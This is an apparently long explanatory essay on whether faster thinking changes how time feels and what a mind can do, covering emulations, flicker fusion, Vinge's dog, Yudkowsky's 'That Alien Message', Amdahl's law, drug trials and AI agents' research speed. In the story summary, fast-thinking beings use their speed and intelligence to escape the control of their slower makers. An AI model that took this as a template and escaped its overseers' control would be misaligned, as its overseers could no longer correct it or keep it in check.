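Von Baer thought that we measure time by counting separate moments of experience. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version. She describes the mind as a clock whose ticks are very short experiences, which she calls quanta (Merino-Rajme 2015, *Featured Philosop-her*). On her view, the more quanta a person registers during an event, the longer it feels.

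Merino-Rajme designed the theory partly to explain why a good party flies by as a whole although its parts don't seem short. She argues that forgetting can't be the reason, because guests don't forget more of a good party than of a dull one. In a later paper, *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, she argues that absorption breaks felt time into fragments. This is meant to explain why time flies even when we listen to music, which requires us to attend to time.

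Mogensen suggests that the number of moments might matter even if nobody counts them. On that version of the theory, the answer for the emulation is simple because it has a million times as many moments per clock second as a person does, both in the office and in the simulated house. The amount of thinking per outside event, by contrast, is a million times ours only in the office.

Researchers disagree about how long a moment is. The table lists several proposals, including the 2 to 3 seconds that some psychologists call the subjective present and the shorter "functional moment", in which the brain combines what we perceive into a single event.

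| Proposed unit | Length | Number per second in a person | Number per second at a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective present | 2 to 3 s | 0.3 to 0.5 | 330,000 to 500,000 |
| Window for combining images | 450 ms | 2.2 | 2.2 million |
| Von Baer's moment | 100 to 170 ms | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 million |
| Cycle of the brain's alpha rhythm | 83 to 125 ms | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 million |
| Functional moment | 30 to 60 ms | 17 to 33 | 17 to 33 million |

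The proposals differ by a factor of up to 100, but the emulation's advantage over a person is a million in every row.

A more basic question is whether experience comes in moments at all. Some evidence that it does comes from spinning wheels. In films, wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards because the camera takes separate pictures, and each picture can catch a spoke just short of where the spoke ahead was in the previous one. People can also see this illusion directly in steady light, which suggests that vision takes separate samples too.

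The window of 450 milliseconds comes from an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues (2020). They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. Two opposite offsets cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds. When the stream contained three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were much closer together. If the brain averaged continuously, it should have combined the last two as well, so the brain seems to close one window before it opens the next.

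Other experiments involve the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of electrical activity in the brain. People with slower alpha rhythms are worse at telling apart events that happen in quick succession. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues (2020) sped up or slowed down the rhythm with a weak current through the scalp, and this changed how long people judged a stimulus to last. This is evidence about judged duration, not the felt duration that the theory is about.

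In 2018 White reviewed the case for separate moments of experience and found it unconvincing. James had already written that consciousness flows rather than coming in joined pieces. Even if the contents of experience change in jumps, there need not be gaps between them. Mogensen compares this to a liquid-crystal screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it.

If experience is continuous, there are no moments to count. An emulation runs in steps, each a millisecond long in the earlier example, but these are part of the program rather than of the experience. Halving their length would double their number, but hardly anyone would expect that to make the emulation's time feel twice as long.

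### How fast a light has to flicker

To compare how finely animals see in time, biologists make a light flicker faster and faster until the animal can no longer distinguish it from a steady one. The rate at which this happens, the flicker-fusion frequency, is around 60 flashes a second (60 hertz) in people. Mogensen gives 146 hertz for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 hertz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. By this measure, these insects see three to six times as finely as we do.

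*Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Kevin Healy and colleagues, 2013) compared 34 vertebrate species and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tended to perceive change at the highest rates. Some animals also react very quickly. An assassin fly needs only 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain.

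Flicker fusion is a poor measure of felt duration, so a fly's higher threshold doesn't show that its day feels several times as long as ours. *The speed of sight* (Haarlem et al., 2024) found that some people stopped seeing a light flicker at about 35 hertz, while others still saw it above 60. Few would say that the second group experiences nearly twice as much time.

How fast a display people can read also depends on the light. In the free-fall experiment, people tested at night could read a display that switched about 40% faster than the daytime group could, presumably because the lights stood out better in the dark. That is no reason to think time feels 40% longer at night.

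Flicker fusion can be a misleading measure because it depends on the slowest link between the lamp and the mind, which in a fast emulation would usually be the camera. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second can't reveal any flicker above 30 hertz, so if the emulation saw the lamp through one, its flicker-fusion frequency would be half the human figure. In the simulated house, where light reaches its simulated eyes directly, the frequency would be 60 million hertz.

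### Counting possible actions

Simon Prosser (2016) starts from a theory that seeing something partly consists of seeing what we could do about it. In Mogensen's summary, Prosser explains how fast time seems to pass by how many actions we perceive as possible in a given interval. A tennis ball would seem slower to a player who sees time for several shots than to one who can barely raise the racket.

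For the emulation, the answer then depends on its equipment. In the simulated house, it could do a million times as much per clock second as a person. If it controlled a human-sized robot in the office, it could pick up a cup no faster than the visitor, so by this measure a second might not feel long to it. With only a network connection, it could write thousands of messages before the visitor finished a word.

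Prosser could reply that shifting attention or starting a new line of thought also counts as an action. The robot's second would then feel long again, but the theory would be closer to Arstila's and would again raise the question of how to count thoughts.

### Could a mind be too slow to be a mind?

All of these theories assume that a mind stays a mind at any speed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned this in *Fast Thinking* (1987), a reply to John Searle. Searle had imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand, without understanding a word. Dennett pointed out that anyone working this way would be hopelessly slow. Intelligence is useful because it lets a creature predict events in time to act on them, so for Dennett a system that can't keep up isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

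An emulation running at a millionth of human speed would take three and a half days to respond to a signal. It would be helpless in our world, but it would cope as well as anyone in a simulated house that ran equally slowly. Dennett's argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about how well a mind's speed matches its surroundings. If intelligence required some absolute speed, an emulation running a million times faster than us could say of us what Dennett said of the man in the room, since by its clock we also take three and a half days to respond.

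Dennett was writing about intelligence, and a helpless mind might still have experiences. Many people think that the same computation always produces the same experience, and therefore that only the order of the steps matters. They can appeal to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which specifies what the machine does next but not how long each step takes.

Mogensen thinks this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of computational theories, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, have long objected that thinking happens in real time and that a complete account must describe its timing. Defenders reply that we can add the timing to the model. Either way, time could still matter to experience even though Turing machines leave it out.

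Emulation offers a partial answer to this. The computer stores the emulation's state, so nothing is lost between steps, and the simulation includes the timing of each signal relative to the others. It leaves out only the absolute pace. Whether that matters may depend on what experiences are like at the smallest scale. Builes and Impagnatiello argue in *Experience and Time* that our most basic experiences don't extend over time, because otherwise they would depend on the future in an implausible way. If they are right, an emulation that paused for a year between steps could perhaps still have its experiences one at a time. If every experience has to unfold over an interval, it's harder to say what would happen to one with a year-long gap in the middle.

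### Does a language model have any sense of time?

Almost all recent experiments on language models' sense of time have tested how they judge duration. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose that models treat tokens as units of time. They asked six models which of two replies had taken longer to write. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time from the text alone, and more often when given the token counts.

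But a token has no fixed length in seconds. A reply of 7,500 tokens takes GPT-5.6 Sol about 139 seconds at the standard speed and 10 seconds on Ultrafast. A model that judged time only by counting tokens would estimate the same duration for both, much like an emulation that didn't know its speed.

Models estimate their own times badly unless they have something like a clock. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8. Newer models do better, but apparently by using clues in the record of their work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three models how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. When the record included timestamps and similar clues, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by only 7%. Without them, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five, and those of GPT-6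 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6.

Asking a model how long something felt wouldn't tell us much. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 60 people and 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length, such as a busy evening and an empty one, and asked which felt longer. The models showed every effect that the people did, usually more strongly. They had learned from human writing what people find long, so a model that called its own wait endless might only be describing how a person would feel.

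## Does more speed make a mind more capable?

Vinge's fast prisoner has more time to think than a person does, but thinks no better. Vinge doubted that extra time could ever produce a better kind of mind, and he used a dog to explain why: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours.

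He expected the answer to be no, and ordinary dogs support him. The world has at least 700 million dogs, which together live a thousand years of dog life about every 45 seconds, and none has proved a theorem. The test is imperfect because separate dogs can't continue one another's thoughts. But a single long-lived dog would also need some way to retain a long argument before the extra centuries could help.

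To see what the example assumes, suppose that a mind makes repeated attempts at a problem, each with the same chance p of success:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a person who makes one attempt a day for 80 years has about a 3% chance of succeeding. A mind a million times faster makes a million attempts in one day of clock time, which gives it a 63% chance, and after a week it has almost certainly succeeded. But if p is zero, the mind will never succeed at any speed. Vinge's example therefore works only if p is zero for the dog, or so close to zero that a thousand years of attempts make no difference.

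That is plausible for a dog, which has no language or numbers. For people, nobody knows which ideas they have no chance of reaching. Human brains have changed little since long before writing, yet they went from making stone tools to producing general relativity. That apparently didn't require a better brain, but it did require thousands of years and a way to store what people learned.

Under Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality, speed can make up for a small chance of success, but a mind with no chance at all would have to improve in quality. Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first creating another kind of mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks that fast minds and better minds have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the other. A fast human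 mind could spend centuries of subjective time learning to design better minds, which a fast dog could not do.

In the version of his talk written for the symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge similarly adds that we might see something different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

### Twenty poodles

*Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post (Bostrom, 1997), described a way to get genius out of dogs without rewiring them. A trainer teaches 20 poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Someone then uploads the poodles' brains to an enormous computer and has them carry out a program one instruction at a time. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program could be a general learning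 algorithm or a simulation of a human genius.

Yudkowsky (1997) replied that Bostrom had made the same mistake as Searle with the man in the Chinese room. In his view, the program is intelligent whether a dog, a person or a computer carries it out. A year later, Bostrom (1998) himself used a dog's brain as an example of something that no amount of speed would make equal to a human mind.

The poodles would also be very slow. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and the poodles take one second to carry out an instruction that does as much as one of those operations. Simulating one second of the genius's thought would then take them 32 million years, or 32 years if they were sped up a million times. A real Turing machine would need far more instructions, so the simulation would take even longer. Speeding up a slow method a million times may therefore not make it useful, even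 if the method can in principle do anything.

### Seven weeks of data and ten years to think

Yudkowsky later made the case for long thought in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars all over the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. The people of this Earth, whose average IQ is 140 by our standards, treat the pattern as binary digits. The flickering stops after seven weeks. By then they have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. The next grid arrives ten years later.

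After those ten years, two theories of the first grid remain. One treats it as a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern in which simple rules determine how each cell changes. The second grid fits a small movement of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The physicists learn from the third how the objects accelerate and have to correct their equations, and by the fifth they know roughly what they will see. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and test the students' theories on the other 224.

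Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity within three frames. At the end of the story, the people use their advantage in speed and intelligence to escape the control of the slower beings who sent the message.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Singling out one of a billion equally likely theories therefore takes at least 30 bits. A reasoner who rules out only a quarter of the remaining possibilities with each observation needs about 72 observations. Neither number depends on how fast the reasoner thinks, though a slow one may not have time to work out everything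 an observation implies.

A single webcam frame holds millions of bits, and a program encoding the laws of general relativity might need only thousands, so the number of bits doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim. But he points out that a bit carries information only about things it is correlated with, and most of his critics' objections concern this condition.

The story is weak evidence that speed makes a mind more capable. Its physicists find the right theory because the author provided one. Besides time to think, they also have a whole planet of gifted colleagues and all the mathematics their ancestors worked out in their own world.

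### Theories that fit equally well

The computational physicist titotal objected in 2023 that a few frames of video are compatible with far too many theories. The floor might pull equally on everything, or the room might be inside an accelerating rocket. Newton's explanation requires a huge mass out of view, so it might seem the least likely of the three to someone who had seen only those frames.

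Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows why long thought doesn't solve this problem. For any two theories A and B:

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (chance of the data under A ÷ chance of the data under B)

If both theories predict the same pictures, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A fast mind can calculate the fraction sooner, but it gets the same answer.

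For example, suppose the mind wants to know whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of distance. When an apple falls one metre, its distance from the Earth's centre changes by only about one part in six million. If both theories give the same pull at the start, their predictions for the apple's final position differ by 26 nanometres, about a twentieth of a wavelength of visible light. No webcam could record a difference that small, so the mind couldn't find it even by studying the recording for a million years.

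The rocket is a more interesting rival explanation, because Einstein began from the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that noticed this from the apple would have taken the first step towards general relativity. It would still lack the evidence that persuaded people the theory was true, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said only that the ideal reasoner would have general relativity on its list of candidates, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. titotal replied that a theory on such a list matters only if the reasoner can use it.

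The list of possible theories would also be extremely long. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write as a program is one of about 2^1,000 strings of that length. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that assumes unlimited computing power. It tries every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If a mind tried programs one after another, a million-fold speedup would let it reach programs only 20 bits longer, or about two and a half characters of text. To find a theory of 1,000 bits, a mind has to make good guesses about where to look, which depends on the quality of its thinking.

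Researchers have begun to test how well language models make such guesses. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. When he described experiments in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. The model mostly failed, even after he gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

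We can't infer much about the leading models from Hla's result, because those models learn from far more text than survives from before 1900. It is hard to give a leading model the same test because later knowledge leaks in. Nick Levine and his colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Zhang's article also describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. Running it a million times faster would have produced the same wrong laws sooner.

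Other models do produce new ideas. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of just trying every case.

### What a factor of a million buys

How much a speedup helps with a well-defined problem depends on how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For example, if a machine breaks a code by trying every possible key, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys. A million is about 2^20, so a machine that runs a million times faster can search keys about 20 bits longer in the same time.

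A millionfold speedup doesn't help much against a modern 128-bit encryption key. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need about 10^16 years, which is hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

| Problem | How the work grows | Gain from a factor of 1,000 | Gain from a factor of 1,000,000 |
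|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a pile of documents | With the length | 1,000 times as many pages | 1,000,000 times as many pages |
| Comparing every pair of items in a list | With the square of the length | A list 32 times as long | A list 1,000 times as long |
| Checking every group of three items | With the cube of the length | A list 10 times as long | A list 100 times as long |
| Trying every key | Doubles with each bit | 10 more bits | 20 more bits |
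| Searching every line of play in chess | About 35-fold with each half-move | 2 more half-moves | 4 more half-moves |
| Trying every order of 20 stops on a route | 21-fold for the next stop, then 22-fold | 2 more stops | 4 more stops |

A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35^4, or 1.5 million, possible sequences of two moves by each player. A player who examined every possibility and began thinking a million times faster could therefore look only about two full moves further ahead.

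Good chess programs search selectively. The standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips any line of play that can't affect the choice of move. At its best, it doubles the depth a program can reach, so a millionfold increase in speed adds eight half-moves instead of four. Modern programs also discard so many unpromising moves that searching another half-move may only double the work, in which case the same increase in speed adds about 20. A better method therefore makes each increase in speed more valuable.

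Better judgment can make up for less speed. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at the level of a top grandmaster while examining fewer than 20,000 a second. It searched 10,000 times more slowly than Deep Blue but was better at choosing which moves to consider.

### What longer thinking adds

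Chess also provides one of the best measurements of how much thinking time helps. Ratings measure strength from results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. As a rule of thumb, a program gains 50 to 70 points each time its thinking time doubles. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings. If every doubling helped equally, they would add 1,000 to 1,400 points, roughly the gap between an ordinary club player and the world champion.

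Later doublings add less, however, partly because very strong programs draw most of their games against each other. A millionfold speedup would also help a program that gets a thousandth of a second per move much more than one that already gets an hour.

Language models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Each doubling of its thinking time added roughly the same number of points to its score on a difficult American school mathematics exam, until the score approached its maximum. On some other tasks, longer reasoning makes models' answers worse because they abandon correct first answers.

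OpenAI also tried giving o1 more attempts at the exam problems. The model solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when a separate scoring system chose the best of 1,000 attempts. A single very fast machine could make those 1,000 attempts one after another and still finish before a slow machine had made its first. Thanks to better training, newer models solve nearly all the problems on such exams at the first attempt.

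Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A fast mind that wrote a thousand plans for a company or a thousand essays on ethics would still have to decide which was best. If its judgment were poor, it might choose one worse than its first.

### The same hours for people and machines

In 2024 METR compared AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks, such as making AI software run faster. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Both could split their time among several attempts and keep the best result.

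The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. In 32 hours they could do as much trial and error as a person could in about two working months, but they still did worse than the experts. They had probably run out of good ideas in the first few hours, while the experts kept learning from what they had tried.

Models have improved quickly since then. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, it would be 64 times as long after two years. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues found some abilities still growing exponentially. The standard service for a leading model writes about 50 tokens a second, much as it did two years earlier. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from models using their steps better, and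 very little from speed.

Mathematics contests show the same change. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some problems. Contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the time limit, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Running the 2024 systems 16 times faster would have brought them within the limit, but they would still have scored only 28 points.

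Models remain weaker at work that depends on judgment. In one of METR's tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train models very effectively by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder for choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is difficult to define and may take years to become clear. A model that can't recognise a good research direction gains little from more speed or more attempts, even if they let it consider a million directions.

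### A person with centuries to spare

None of this evidence comes from a person who had centuries to think. Pure mathematics is probably the best field in which to imagine such a person, since it needs no laboratory. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. A mind running a million times faster than ours could do 357 years of thinking in just over three hours.

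One person probably could not have found the proof in that time. Wiles worked largely alone for seven years, but he used ideas that generations of other mathematicians had developed, often for unrelated reasons. A lone mathematician starting in 1637 would never have had to retire or train a successor, but would have had to invent all of those ideas and might have spent the first two centuries on an approach that didn't work.

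More researchers don't seem to produce proportionally more discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. These figures are rough, since lists of famous advances partly measure fame. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can't read or notice most of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and one argued that general relativity could be invented only once. A single fast mind would know about all its own work, which would give it an advantage over a large community if the commenter is right, but it would also soon run out of easy discoveries if the others are right.

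Skill also improves more and more slowly with practice. Suppose each doubling of practice makes a person 20% quicker at some task. Going from 10 years of practice to 20 brings one such improvement, but the next one takes another 20 years, and a person with a thousand years of practice would need another thousand.

Memory may be less of a limit than it first appears. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured, everything a person took in over a thousand years would total about 40 gigabytes. If a brain has 10^15 connections and each can store one byte, it could hold 25 million years' worth. But brains don't store memories as neatly as a disk does, and new learning can interfere with old, so a person might forget the early centuries long before the space ran out.

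Habit could be the greater problem. Hanson expects emulations to become inflexible after a few centuries of their own time, and Vinge thought a mind of fixed capacity would be repeating itself after a few thousand years. An operator could avoid this by saving a copy of the emulation at age 30 and starting a new one from that copy whenever the current one became inflexible or repetitive. Each new emulation could read its predecessors' notes.

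But at 1,000 words a day, a century of notes would come to 36.5 million words, which would take more than a year to read full-time at an ordinary speed. After 5,000 years, reading everything would take about 64 working years, and each new copy would be old before it could add anything. The copies would have to rely on summaries and hope that whoever wrote them had recognised what was important.

The operator could instead enlarge the emulation's memory or change how it learns. Vinge concluded that a mind must grow to live indefinitely, and he wondered how much fellow feeling it would then have for the person it used to be. A mind that had grown this way might well do things no human could, but, as with Vinge's rewired dog, those abilities would come from more than speed.

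## What can fast thinking not hurry?

If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a researcher has to wait a week for it, however fast they think. Most projects mix thinking with this kind of waiting. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow part of a job limits how much speeding up the rest can help. He was writing about computers that could share only part of a job among several processors, but the same arithmetic applies to minds.

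Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and the rest goes on things that run at their usual pace. If the thinking becomes s times as fast, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its former time. The speedup for the whole project, now called Amdahl's law, is therefore:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 90% of the time a project needs, a mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the project only ten times faster. If thinking takes 99% of the time, the mind finishes a hundred times faster.

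| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speedup at a factor of 10 | At a factor of 1,000 | At a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | 999 | 500,000 |

In the last row, all but 32 seconds of a year-long project is thinking. Because those 32 seconds aren't sped up, thinking a million times faster makes the whole project only about half a million times faster.

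AI agents already run into this limit. The software developer Martin Alderson gives rough figures for one turn of an agent's work: 40 seconds for the model to write, 15 for its tools to run and 10 for a person to review the result. If the model wrote five times as fast, the turn would take 33 seconds instead of 65, about half as long. Even if the model wrote instantly, the turn would still take 25 seconds.

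The share of time spent waiting can change, though. If a fast mind did the reviewing too, only the 15 seconds of tool use would be left. A fast mind could also improve the tools. One programmer who discussed Cannell's slow computer planned to begin by writing a compiler that split its work among many machines. Even if writing the compiler took 100,000 subjective years, it would be ready in about five weeks of clock time.

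### A year in a day

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* as an example. Two people go in and live through a year while one day passes outside. Everything in the room speeds up 365 times, including their bodies.

Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. The occupants age a year for each year they spend inside, so somebody could collect a dozen doctorates in a few weeks of clock time but would come out middle-aged. Nothing can enter or leave before the year is up, so the food has to keep for a year and a researcher whose hard drive fails cannot order another. Research also depends on other people noticing mistakes, and a small group cut off from everyone else could easily spend the year on a bad idea.

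The chamber would mainly suit people in a race. A hedge fund might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start on the market, and Google might send in programmers to clear a year's worth of bugs. But Google would still have to test the programmers' changes in the real world, review them and send them to customers. The chamber would be less useful for computing, because a company can usually run 365 servers for a day outside instead of one server for a year inside. The exceptions are calculations whose steps have to be done in order.

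Gwern compares the chamber with a brain emulation running 365 times as fast as a person and finds that most of the drawbacks disappear. The emulation doesn't age. It can use the internet, although a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. While it waits, it can work on something else or slow to normal speed. Power stations and chip factories outside still supply it. Gwern suspects that people who expect little from faster minds are picturing somebody shut in the chamber.

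Waiting is a bigger problem at a factor of a million. An experiment that runs for 12 hours overnight would last six months for the 365-fold emulation, which could do other work in the meantime. For the millionfold emulation, the experiment would last almost 1,400 years. That emulation could pause until morning, but then it would get no benefit from its speed that night.

The chamber also has an advantage over an emulation because it speeds up the ageing of objects inside it. Gwern suggests using it to mature wine and cheese, and to test whether a disc designed to last 10,000 years really does, which would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. It could also speed up experiments on ageing in primates, whereas an emulation would have to wait for the animals to age at the normal rate.

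### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects to the idea that enough thought can solve any problem, which he calls "thinkism" in an essay on his blog, The Technium. He found the idea in an article that favoured building superhuman AI and said even humans could probably solve certain difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly answered that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, and that no AI could come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by studying past nuclear experiments. Kelly (2017) repeated the objection in an article about fears of superhuman AI, arguing that progress depends on more than intelligence.

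Kelly is right that thought can't replace missing evidence, as with the falling apple. But a fast mind can also ask for experiments. Kelly's argument rules out an instant cure for ageing, but we can't use it to estimate whether the cure would take five years or 500.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to estimate this kind of delay in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) compares the problem to that of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted people to ask, similarly, how much a little more intelligence helps when something else is scarce.

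He named five things that might be scarce or get in the way. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarizes them. Experiments take real time. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are so complex that extra intelligence barely improves predictions about them. People may resist a change, or it may be impossible to leave them out of the process. Finally, the laws of physics set absolute limits.

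Amodei still expected rapid progress. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, he estimated that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work had to go at its old pace, even an infinitely fast mind could speed up the whole by no more than tenfold. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps his earlier definition of powerful AI, which includes working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, about 91% of the work in biology would have to be thinking for the whole to speed up tenfold, if nothing else about the work changed.

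But he predicted in the 2024 essay that intelligence would at first run into these limits constantly and then get around most of them. A reader quoted in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought he was still too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid a given bottleneck.

### Fewer experiments, and more of them at once

The reader's reply is strongest where researchers now waste experiments. Suppose that one of 1,024 chemicals stops cells from dividing, and that each test takes a week. Testing the chemicals one by one could take almost 20 years, but a researcher could find the right one in ten weeks by mixing half of the remaining candidates together each week and keeping whichever half contains it.

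With better planning, one week is enough. An experimenter can number the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Testing all ten at the same time gives a pattern of results that shows the number of the chemical responsible.

So a good plan can save 99.9% of the time without making the cells grow any faster. This plan doesn't require fast thinking to invent, but others might take years of tedious work. A mind a million times faster than ours could spend a thousand subjective years on a plan in less than nine hours. It would then wait another 19,000 subjective years for the week-long experiment to finish.

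Running tests at the same time also depends on knowing all of them in advance. In most research, the result of one experiment changes which experiment is worth doing next. If a discovery takes 50 such experiments in a row and each lasts a week, running more at once can't bring the total below 50 weeks, though a mind with better judgment might need only 20 experiments.

Simulation can sometimes replace physical experiments. It works well for problems such as airflow over a wing, where engineers know the physics and can check their models against measurements. It works less well for new drugs, because a model of the body can only show the effects of mechanisms someone has included, and surprising side effects usually come from mechanisms nobody knew about.

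### A proof and a drug trial

Mathematics is the best case for a fast mind because a proof doesn't require anyone to grow, build or measure anything. The local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991 when OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), eight days after the models found the proof.

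Even mathematics involves some waiting, because people want to check and understand results. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so formal proofs can remove much of this delay.

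Drug trials are close to the opposite extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and on 9 September 2026 gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that as three to four million years.

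More patients could shorten a trial of this type, but only up to a point. Suppose that untreated patients get steadily worse and the drug slows their decline. The difference between the two groups starts at zero and grows with time, so a trial half as long has to detect a difference half as large. By the usual statistics, this takes four times as many patients:

patients needed = constant ÷ (length of trial)²

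If a one-year trial needed 500 patients, a five-week trial would need about 50,000. If all eight billion people on Earth had the disease and signed up, the trial could in theory finish in about two hours, which would still feel like 250 years to a mind a million times faster than ours. In practice the trial would have to run much longer, since a drug may need weeks to start working and some side effects take a year or more to appear.

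A fast mind could help more before the trial begins. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a mind that predicted failures better could save the years companies now spend testing those drugs. But someone would still have to give the promising drugs to patients and see what happened.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Research on AI falls between these cases. The experiments run on computers, so nobody waits for cells or patients, but training a large model still takes time and many chips. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents have sped up the company's own work.

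The Rundown AI reports that the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over.

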